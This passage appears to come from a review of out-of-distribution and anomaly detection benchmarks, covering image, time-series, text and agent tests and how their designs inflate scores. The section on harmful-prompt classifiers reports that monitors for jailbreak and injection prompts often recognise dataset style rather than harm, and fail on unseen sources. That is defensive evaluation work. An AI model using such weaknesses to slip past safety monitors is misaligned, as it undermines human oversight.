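These averages understate how badly the MSP ranks the shifted digits. The ID images consist of 10,000 MNIST digits, 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 USPS digits, so 22% are MNIST. The AUROC for the mixture is the average of its parts' AUROCs, weighted by size. If the MNIST part still scores 0.888 against notMNIST, the shifted digits must score about 0.17 for the average to be 0.325. The network would then be more confident about a random typeface letter than about a random shifted digit roughly 83% of the time.

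This is a failure if the aim is to find new classes, but the low confidence may be appropriate. The network is LeNet-5, a small 1990s design trained only on neat white digits against black, so it probably misreads many of the house numbers. The full-spectrum test rewards a detector for accepting a house number whether or not the classifier reads it correctly.

In the more practical X-ray test, a classifier trained to identify COVID-19 from one collection of chest X-rays has to accept chest X-rays from other hospitals or machines. The MSP's AUROC was 0.321 against bone X-rays and 0.113 against CT scans, so the classifier was usually more confident about a CT scan than about a chest X-ray. Hong and colleagues' medical definition could instead count a change of hospital as OOD.

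The OBJECTS test may label the same kind of image as both ID and OOD. Its covariate-shifted ID images include ImageNet photographs of cats and other animals, and it uses Tiny ImageNet, which contains the same animals, as OOD data. Unless someone removed the overlap, a detector has to accept one ImageNet photograph of a cat and reject another. The MSP's average near-OOD AUROC on this test was 0.716.

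### What low-level statistics can detect

Yang and colleagues think that detectors based on a classifier's outputs rely too much on appearance. Their own score, SEM, tries to remove it:

$$s_{\text{SEM}}(x)=\log p(\text{top-layer features})-\log p(\text{low-level statistics})$$

The top-layer features reflect both an image's class and its appearance. The low-level statistics are the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, taken over the whole image. They capture properties such as contrast and texture but not where anything is, so they reveal little about shape. The method estimates each density with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training images. If content and appearance vary independently, subtracting the second term leaves only the density of the content. This resembles the likelihood ratios that divide out an image's background, and it has a similar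 weakness, because content and appearance are rarely independent. Photographs of ships, for example, usually contain a lot of blue.

The table compares AUROCs on the digit test. "Ordinary" means that only MNIST digits count as ID. The last column uses the low-level statistics alone.

| OOD images | MSP, ordinary | MSP, full-spectrum | SEM, ordinary | SEM, full-spectrum | Low-level statistics, ordinary |
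|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 0.888 | 0.325 | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.994 | 0.397 | 0.950 | 0.802 | 0.999 |
| Textures | 0.993 | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.745 | 0.999 |
| Places365 | 0.982 | 0.502 | 0.938 | 0.676 | 1.000 |

The low-level statistics detect almost every OOD image on the ordinary test. Yang and colleagues conclude that measuring appearance is enough to solve that test, which defeats its purpose if the goal is to recognise new classes. They also describe the statistics as a near-perfect detector of covariate shift. The evidence for this is less direct, because the OOD images in these comparisons differ from MNIST in both class and appearance. The results do not show how well the statistics would detect a change in appearance alone, such as a slightly blurred 3.

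SEM does much better than the MSP on the full-spectrum test, but subtracting appearance explains only part of the improvement. The top-layer density alone already gave an average AUROC of 0.873 on near-OOD images and 0.608 on far-OOD images. Subtraction raised these to 0.885 and 0.697. The low-level statistics alone reached 0.726 on far-OOD images, slightly better than SEM. The reported results use the best of four settings for the mixture models, and the other three gave far-OOD averages between 0.602 and 0.649.

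Ignoring appearance makes detection worse when appearance is informative. On the ordinary test, SEM's AUROC against textures was 0.773, compared with 0.993 for the MSP. On the X-ray test, SEM's AUROC was 0.995 against CT scans but only 0.525 against the photographs in CIFAR-10.

### Results on ImageNet

The same drop occurs with larger images. Guglielmo and Masana tested 22 scores on a full-spectrum version of the ImageNet benchmark, using a ResNet-50. The energy score's average AUROC fell from 0.840 on the standard version to 0.667 on the full-spectrum one, and its FPR95 rose from 50.5% to 68.8%. ASH had the highest average AUROC on the full-spectrum version, at 0.763.

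Near-OOD images were the hardest to detect. On SSB-hard, whose images come from other classes of the larger ImageNet, no method scored above 0.613. KNN scored 0.438, so it tended to rank images of new classes as more familiar than the mixture of ordinary and shifted ID images, but it scored 0.903 against textures. Distance in feature space can apparently separate textures from objects even when it can no longer separate new objects from altered familiar ones.

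In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead corrupt both the ID and the OOD images. They apply 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at its highest severity. Because every image is corrupted, a detector cannot separate ID from OOD images just by detecting corruption. The table gives averages over five OOD datasets for a RegNetY network trained on ImageNet. DART is the paper's proposed method.

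| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.869 | 0.728 | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 | 79.2% | 97.8% |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 | 16.0% | 19.2% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of scores like the Mahalanobis distance on corrupted images to statistics computed from the clean training images, which no longer describe the corrupted ones. This may be right, but outdated statistics alone would probably push the AUROC towards 0.5. The value of 0.263 is well below that, which means corrupted images of known classes usually look *less* familiar than corrupted images of new classes.

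The results were lower on CIFAR-100, which has smaller images. With a Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, corruption reduced the MSP's AUROC from 0.843 to 0.634 and raised its FPR95 from 60.2% to 85.4%. On the corrupted images, DART had an AUROC of 0.813 and an FPR95 of 38.9%.

DART adapts to the images it receives. It processes them in batches and uses the MSP to split the first batch into probable ID and probable OOD images. The average features of each group become a prototype. If d_ID and d_OOD are an image's distances from the two prototypes, its score is

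$$s(x)=\frac{d_{\text{OOD}}}{d_{\text{ID}}+d_{\text{OOD}}}$$

An image three times as far from the OOD prototype as from the ID prototype scores 0.75. DART uses these scores to split each new batch into two groups, then moves each prototype slightly towards the average of its group. It does this at several layers and averages the scores, because noise and blur degrade features at different layers. Every tenth batch, it also checks whether the two prototypes have swapped places.

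DART therefore learns what the OOD images look like from the test stream, which an ordinary detector cannot do. In the main tests, half of each batch of 200 images was OOD. In an experiment with a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist images, DART's AUROC was 0.965 with this mixture but fell to 0.703 when only 10% of the images were OOD. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly kept it at 0.892 even when the later batches were 99% ID, but someone would have to arrange for half of those first 1,000 images to be OOD.

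DART also assumes that the ID and OOD images share the same conditions. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the ID images severely and the OOD images only mildly, the AUROC was 0.003, an almost perfect reversal of the correct ranking. They suspect that the check for swapped prototypes did not correct the error because confidence was lower on the known classes than on the new ones. They consider such a difference in severity unlikely within one environment. That is reasonable for a car driving through snow, but less so for a website that receives photographs from thousands of cameras.

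### The cost of training for uncertainty

Outlier exposure can make a classifier itself worse at handling covariate shift. It adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\Big]$$

The first term trains the network to label ID images correctly, and the second trains it to give all K classes equal probability on outside images. With ten classes, the second term reaches its minimum of 2.30 when the probabilities are equal. It is 4.56 when one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, which corresponds to a confidence of 94%.

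Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. They used TIN-597 for the outlier images, following OpenOOD v1.5. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%. It also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

They attribute the loss of accuracy to the network learning to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs, some of which may resemble altered versions of the known classes. Low confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest probability, so the extra training must also have changed the top class for some inputs. The experiment used one network design and one set of outside images, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. It still shows that a better OOD score can come with a worse classifier, which a benchmark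 that measures only detection would miss.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A runtime monitor checks a network's predictions during use and discards those that seem unsafe. Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by how well they discard incorrect predictions instead of how well they detect OOD inputs.

Suppose a classifier receives 9,000 clear photographs and 1,000 blurred ones, all of known classes. It correctly classifies 95% of the clear photographs and 80% of the blurred ones. The table shows what a perfect detector would do with each group under three goals.

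| Photograph and prediction | Number | Find new classes | Find changes in appearance | Find wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, right | 8,550 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clear, wrong | 450 | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred, right | 800 | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred, wrong | 200 | Accept | Flag | Flag |

A perfect blur detector would have an AUROC of 1 for separating clear photographs from blurred ones, but only 0.61 for separating right predictions from wrong ones. It would catch 200 of the 650 errors, and the other 800 of its 1,000 alarms would be for correct predictions. Rejecting the flagged photographs would reduce the error rate from 6.5% of all answers to 5% of accepted answers. A perfect detector of new classes would not remove any of the errors in this example.

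Guérin and colleagues report both kinds of mismatch in experiments on popular datasets. They found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that detects errors best. They also found that removing erroneous examples from the training data helped produce better monitors.

Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of the MSP and GRAM shows how OOD results can mislead someone choosing a monitor. The two scores separated correctly classified images from OOD images about equally well, but only the MSP helped catch the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

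Error detection results are hard to compare across classifiers because the inputs to flag depend on the classifier. A weak classifier may make many obvious mistakes that a monitor can easily catch, while a stronger one makes only a few subtle ones. The monitor on the weak classifier could then have the higher AUROC even though users receive more wrong answers. A fairer comparison of whole systems would also report how many inputs each system accepts and what share of its answers to those inputs are wrong.

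### When no available answer is right

One objection to scoring by errors is that inputs from new classes have no correct answer to compare with the prediction. If a classifier can output only "cat" or "dog", neither label is right for a fox.

The usual reply is that the fox has a correct label, but the classifier cannot give it. Li and colleagues write that the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label" for a new class. Every prediction on such an input is therefore an error, and a monitor should flag it. Scoring a monitor on how well it detects errors then covers new classes as well as mistakes on known ones. The MSP's confusion of new classes with misclassified images of known ones also no longer matters, because the monitor should flag both.

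This reply works well for foxes, but less well when people disagree about the label, as with the liger, or when an image is too corrupted for anyone to say what it shows. Anyone who evaluates a monitor by the errors it catches also has to decide how many foxes to include. If foxes make up most of the errors, a monitor can get a good score by finding them and still miss most of the dogs that the classifier calls cats.

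Correct answers can also be a problem because a classifier may be right by luck. Hong and colleagues' model distinguishes two lung conditions on X-rays. If it receives CT slices and its answers amount to guesses, it will still be right about half the time. If flags are scored by whether the model made an error, a flag on each lucky guess will count as a false alarm. Hong and colleagues would always reject the CT slices, as a hospital surely would. For this kind of covariate shift, whether the model had any basis for its answer matters more than whether the answer was right.

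### Naming the kind of shift

A single flag doesn't identify the type of shift, so the user can't tell from it what to do next. A blurred photograph may only need retaking, while a photograph of a fox, if the model has no fox class, needs a person to identify the animal and perhaps a new class in the model. A change of scanner may require retesting the whole system. DISC, the diffusion-based method from *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, can classify the type of shift. It needs labelled examples of each type, so it is best suited to changes that designers expect.

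It would be simpler to keep separate scores for appearance and content. SEM already calculates a density for low-level statistics, but subtracts it to produce one number. If a system reported that density separately, a hospital could use it to find unusual-looking scans to check, while a photo app could ignore it. Many inputs would still affect both scores, since an unfamiliar object usually also changes the colours and textures in the picture.

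## Do benchmarks for anomalies, text and agents have the same faults?

Benchmarks for sensor readings, text and autonomous agents have many of the same problems as image benchmarks. A very simple rule may solve the test, or a detector may succeed by recognising where the data came from. But these fields define "normal" differently, so a design that is a fault in one can be reasonable in another.

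### Time series and one line of code

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the demand for taxis in a city over several months. The most common task is to find when something unusual happened. "Normal" means the typical behaviour of one system. A rare event such as Thanksgiving counts as an anomaly, even though it belongs to the same process as every other day.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) examines four popular collections, known as Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and OMNI. It calls a problem trivial if one line of standard MATLAB code can solve it using only basic operations, such as a mean, a maximum or the difference between neighbouring values, and no ready-made clustering or classification function.

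For the 367 series in the Yahoo collection, they used variants of one rule, which flags a value x_t if it differs too much from the value before it:

$$|x_t-x_{t-1}|>u\,m_t+c\,s_t+b$$

Here m_t and s_t are the mean and standard deviation of the differences within a window of k points, u is either 0 or 1, and c and b are fixed numbers. Some variants keep the sign of the difference, so they flag only upward jumps. The rule solved 316 of the 367 problems, or 86.1%. For 193 of them, comparing each jump with b was enough.

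Wu and Keogh used the correct answers to choose the best k, c and b for each series, so their 86.1% is not the score of a detector that anyone could use on new data. Just and Ghosal's linear rule for clothes and digits was not a real detector either. Wu and Keogh accept that their line of code contains "magic numbers", but their result still shows that most of the labelled anomalies are simple jumps. Finding them is therefore poor evidence that a detector has learned anything more complicated about a system's behaviour.

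They found three other faults in these collections:

- **Too many anomalies.** In some NASA series, a single anomalous stretch covers more than half of the test data. Frequent anomalies also make scoring difficult. Suppose a weakening pump spoils a batch every night for ten nights. A detector that catches only the first night could save ten batches, and one that catches only the last could save one, yet both have found one anomaly out of ten.
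- **Wrong labels.** Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label as much, including Independence Day and a large street protest. A detector that found those events would get a low score for doing its job well. They also attribute the anomaly labelled as the New York marathon to the clocks changing on the same day.
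- **Anomalies near the end.** Many machines run until they fail, so the recording stops soon after the anomaly. In the Yahoo data, a rule that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right.

As a replacement, Wu and Keogh built the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, in which each test series contains exactly one anomaly. A detector's score is the share of series in which it locates the anomaly correctly. To be sure of the labels, they often relied on a second source of information. In one series, a recording of a patient's pulse, they located the anomaly using an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time. In another, a recording of the footsteps of someone with a limp, they replaced one step of the good foot with a step of the bad one. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the odd step by looking carefully.

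This design makes the results easy to interpret, but it doesn't test whether a detector can decide if an anomaly is present at all. A detector that always flags the most suspicious point could score 100% on the archive and still raise constant false alarms on a healthy machine. Wu and Keogh recognise this and recommend testing for false alarms separately. Later suites such as TSB-UAD (2022) and TAB (2025) instead provide large collections of series and a common procedure for comparing detectors.

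Wu and Keogh also want researchers to state which changes a detector should ignore. They ran two detectors on a minute of heartbeats with one obvious abnormal beat, and both found it. After they added noise, Discord, which compares stretches of the series with one another, still found the beat, but the neural network Telemanom did not. One recording is not enough to show which method is better, but it illustrates the kind of covariate shift that an average score would hide.

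### Damaged products

MVTec-AD, which Paul Bergmann and colleagues released in 2019, is the best-known test of sensory anomalies. It contains more than 5,000 photographs of 15 kinds of objects and textures, such as bottles, screws and carpet. Detectors train only on photographs of undamaged items, then have to pick out items with defects such as scratches, dents and contamination. The undamaged and damaged items are of the same kind and were photographed in the same set-up, so a detector can't succeed merely by recognising a different dataset.

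The main weakness of MVTec AD is that it leaves detectors little room to improve. PatchCore, a 2021 method that compares small patches of an image with stored patches from undamaged items, reached an AUROC of 99.6%. Newer sets include harder cases. MVTec LOCO adds logical anomalies, such as a missing or misplaced part, which can leave every small patch looking normal. MVTec AD 2, from 2025, adds transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. Because a detector should flag defects regardless of the lighting, the set tests tolerance of covariate shift as well as detection.

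### When a topic or an opinion counts as an anomaly

Few text datasets have labelled anomalies, so researchers usually adapt datasets intended for classification. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) converted eight such datasets for *NLP-ADBench*. In a collection of news stories, for example, they treated the "World" category as anomalous and other topics, such as sports and technology, as normal. They discarded most of the World stories so that the rest made up 3.85% of the data.

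World news was not rare in the original collection, and there is nothing wrong with the stories. Making them rare in the benchmark has little effect on the results, because detectors train on 70% of the normal stories and no anomalies. All the World stories go into the test set, where they make up about 12%, but the main metric, AUROC, does not depend on that share. The test therefore measures whether a detector that has learned some topics can recognise another, much like holding out one class of CIFAR-10.

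The choice of anomaly class can also produce doubtful labels. *NLP-ADBench* gives two World stories as typical anomalies, but both are about share prices. Business is one of the normal categories in this collection, so it would be reasonable for a detector to classify these stories as normal.

Xiao and Fan (2026), in *Text-ADBench*, use the same approach but do not make the anomalies rare. They define an anomaly as a text that deviates significantly from the majority, and give an abusive film review as an example. In their film review test, however, they label all positive reviews as normal and all negative ones as anomalies, and the test set has five negative reviews for every three positive ones. In another test, the normal emails come from two people at Enron with more than 10,000 emails each, and the anomalous ones come from accounts with only one email. A detector could do well there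 by learning what those two people usually write about.

Xiao and Fan converted each text into a list of numbers in 33 ways and tried ten detectors on each version. The highest average AUROC for any version was only 0.565 on film reviews, but 0.982 on one of their tests on Wikipedia topics. Positive and negative reviews share most of their subject matter, so the detectors probably responded more to topic than to opinion. We can't tell from the low score whether they would have detected an abusive review. In the Wikipedia tests, each of five topics is treated as normal in turn, so the same article can be normal in one test and anomalous in another.

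Spam is closer to what most users mean by an anomaly, and testing on it changes which detector looks best. LUNAR, a method based on nearby examples, scored highest on five of the eight datasets in *NLP-ADBench* when applied to text representations from OpenAI. On spam text messages, it scored 0.719, while DATE, which looks for out-of-place words, scored 0.940. The spam messages contain many phone numbers, codes and odd spellings, which suit DATE, whereas an article on an unfamiliar news topic may contain no strange words.

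These tests are useful for a newspaper that wants to notice new topics. They are weak evidence that a method can detect fraud, errors or threats, because those may occur within a familiar topic and in ordinary language.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers of language models often add a classifier that looks for harmful prompts, including attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear classifier on them. This classifier learns from both harmful and harmless prompts, so it is not an OOD detector. The question is whether it still works on prompts from an unfamiliar source.

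Researchers usually test such a classifier with cross-validation. Fomin shuffled all the prompts, divided them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Every dataset therefore contributed to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead involves training on all the datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, leaving 17. The table gives the AUROC for four language models.

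| Language model | Cross-validation | Leaving out whole datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores as more harmful than a random harmful one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The 8.8% comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ, and this could explain some of the rise. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't.

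One likely reason for the gap is that many of the datasets contain only one kind of prompt. Six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier can infer a prompt's label from its source. It could learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless without learning what makes a prompt harmful. The source is easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using features that another network had extracted from them. A model's activations can therefore reveal a text's source even when its confidence does not, as with Li and colleagues' language-inference model.

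This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, and he does not claim that they cause the gap. When he removed the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, so some of the information about the source apparently also helps to recognise harm. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

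Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack. The lower score then reflects both new content and new formatting, and the design does not separate their effects. This matters less to someone who wants to know how well a classifier will work on a new source, which will often differ in both respects. Individual results vary widely. Without training on the InjecAgent dataset, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in it with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model.

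### Harm or house style?

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats the detection of harmful prompts as an OOD problem. Its method, T3, learns only from safe prompts. It converts each prompt into three numerical representations, measures where the prompt lies relative to its neighbours and a reference set of safe prompts, and flags unusual patterns. A method that needs no harmful examples would be valuable because an attacker may invent a kind of prompt that nobody has labelled.

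In most of their tests, Ganguly and colleagues took the safe prompts from collections of chatbot instructions and the harmful text from elsewhere. OffensEval, for example, consists of social-media posts, so a detector can succeed by distinguishing instructions from posts. They used only prompts marked as harmful or adversarial from WildGuardMix, even though it also contains safe ones, and took the safe prompts from their usual collections. The table gives AUROCs for one version of T3.

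| Test | Source of safe text | Source of harmful text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Instruction collections | OffensEval | 0.994 |
| WildGuardMix | Instruction collections | WildGuardMix | 0.888 |
| XSTest | Instruction collections | XSTest | 0.580 |
| OR-Bench | OR-Bench | OR-Bench | 0.934 |
| hh-rlhf | Responses that people preferred | Responses that people rejected | About 0.5 |

The result on OR-Bench is the best evidence that T3 detects more than the source of a prompt, because the safe and harmful prompts came from the same benchmark. T3 was trained on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, then tested on whether it rejected truly harmful ones. But its lead over other methods was much smaller on this test. DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, scored 0.827 on OffensEval, far below T3, but its 0.931 on OR-Bench was almost the same as T3's score.

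On hh-rlhf, no method, including T3, did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues explain that the "safe" responses contain a lot of toxic language and that the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. A rejected response is also not necessarily harmful, because people may have found the other one more helpful. The test is therefore a poor measure of harm, though for a different reason than OffensEval. The XSTest result shows that a different source does not guarantee a high score, so dataset style can't explain every success.

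Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3 works in 14 languages after training on safe English text, with AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 on one multilingual benchmark. English scored about the same as the others, so T3 could detect harmful prompts without relying on a foreign language. But the test does not show whether T3 would accept a harmless question in German. T3 also scored above 0.995 on harmful prompts about programming, but it might reject harmless programming questions too. A simple check would be to test T3 on harmless prompts in the same language or on the same subject.

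Their false-alarm figures also seem not to match their description. They describe FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The OR-Bench figures also fit the number of harmful prompts rather than safe ones. The reported figures therefore seem to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones. This is the usual definition in OOD detection, but it does not measure how often a system refuses safe requests, which is what OR-Bench is for.

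### Faults that develop over time

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a fault can change all its later observations and actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on an agent trained to land a small simulated spacecraft. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and chooses whether to fire one of three engines. The benchmark defines "normal" as the flights this agent makes when nothing is wrong.

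The benchmark compares eight detectors. Three look for unusual values, using the Mahalanobis distance, an estimate of density, or a network that reconstructs its input. Two predict what should happen next. One, PEDM, measures how far the observed state is from the predictions of several networks, and the other measures how much several models' predictions differ. The remaining three follow the flight over time. One summarises recent readings, one adds up small deviations, and one measures how quickly similar flights diverge.

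Each detector learns from 30 normal flights. The test covers nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each, and every fault starts at step 166 of 500. The benchmark adds five of the faults to recordings of normal flights. It applies the other four during the flight because they affect what happens next. A stuck engine, for example, changes where the spacecraft goes and what the agent does. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm. The maximum is 334, which is also the value used when there was no alarm.

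| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Summary of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Summary of recent readings | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Summary of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
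| Exaggerated movement | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Exaggerated movement only when the agent fires the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Exaggeration that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The first four faults are close to trivial in Wu and Keogh's sense, because they make the readings themselves look strange. Late readings are much harder to detect. Each one is an ordinary state that the spacecraft was in a few steps earlier, so only its relation to the other readings and actions can reveal the fault. Difficulty also depends on how severe the designers make a fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when each movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when it was 1.15 times.

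A detector can score well by tracking elapsed time alone, as in the recordings of machines that run until they fail. The simplest way to calculate AUROC is to compare scores after the fault begins with scores before it. A detector that reported only the step number would then get an AUROC of 1, since every step after the fault begins comes later than every step before it. Real detectors can benefit from the same effect, because a spacecraft behaves differently near the ground than high above it. The detector that measures how flights drift apart separated early from late steps with an AUROC of 0.812 on flights with no fault.

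The AUROCs in the table avoid this problem by comparing scores from a faulty flight with scores from the same steps of a normal flight that had the same starting conditions. The step counter would then score 0.5. With this matching, the average over all nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539 for the detector that measures drifting flights, but only from 0.935 to 0.874 for PEDM. When a fault is applied during a flight, the two flights may soon diverge, so a detector can score well by detecting the fault's consequences rather than the fault itself. This is probably how the density score detects a stuck engine control.

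Even a matched AUROC does not show whether an alarm comes in time. PEDM had the highest average AUROC but took 271.9 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was its highest score on held-out normal data. Many faulty steps scored higher than the matching normal steps but stayed below that threshold. The summary of recent readings had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but took 49.2 steps on average. For exaggerated movement, it raised an alarm after 26.9 steps, about 270 steps sooner than PEDM.

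A short delay can also be misleading, since a detector that raises alarms all the time will raise one soon after a fault begins. When the movement was exaggerated only while the main engine fired, the detector that adds up small deviations was the fastest, with a delay of 145.9 steps. Its AUROC on that fault was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its early alarms were probably not a response to the fault.
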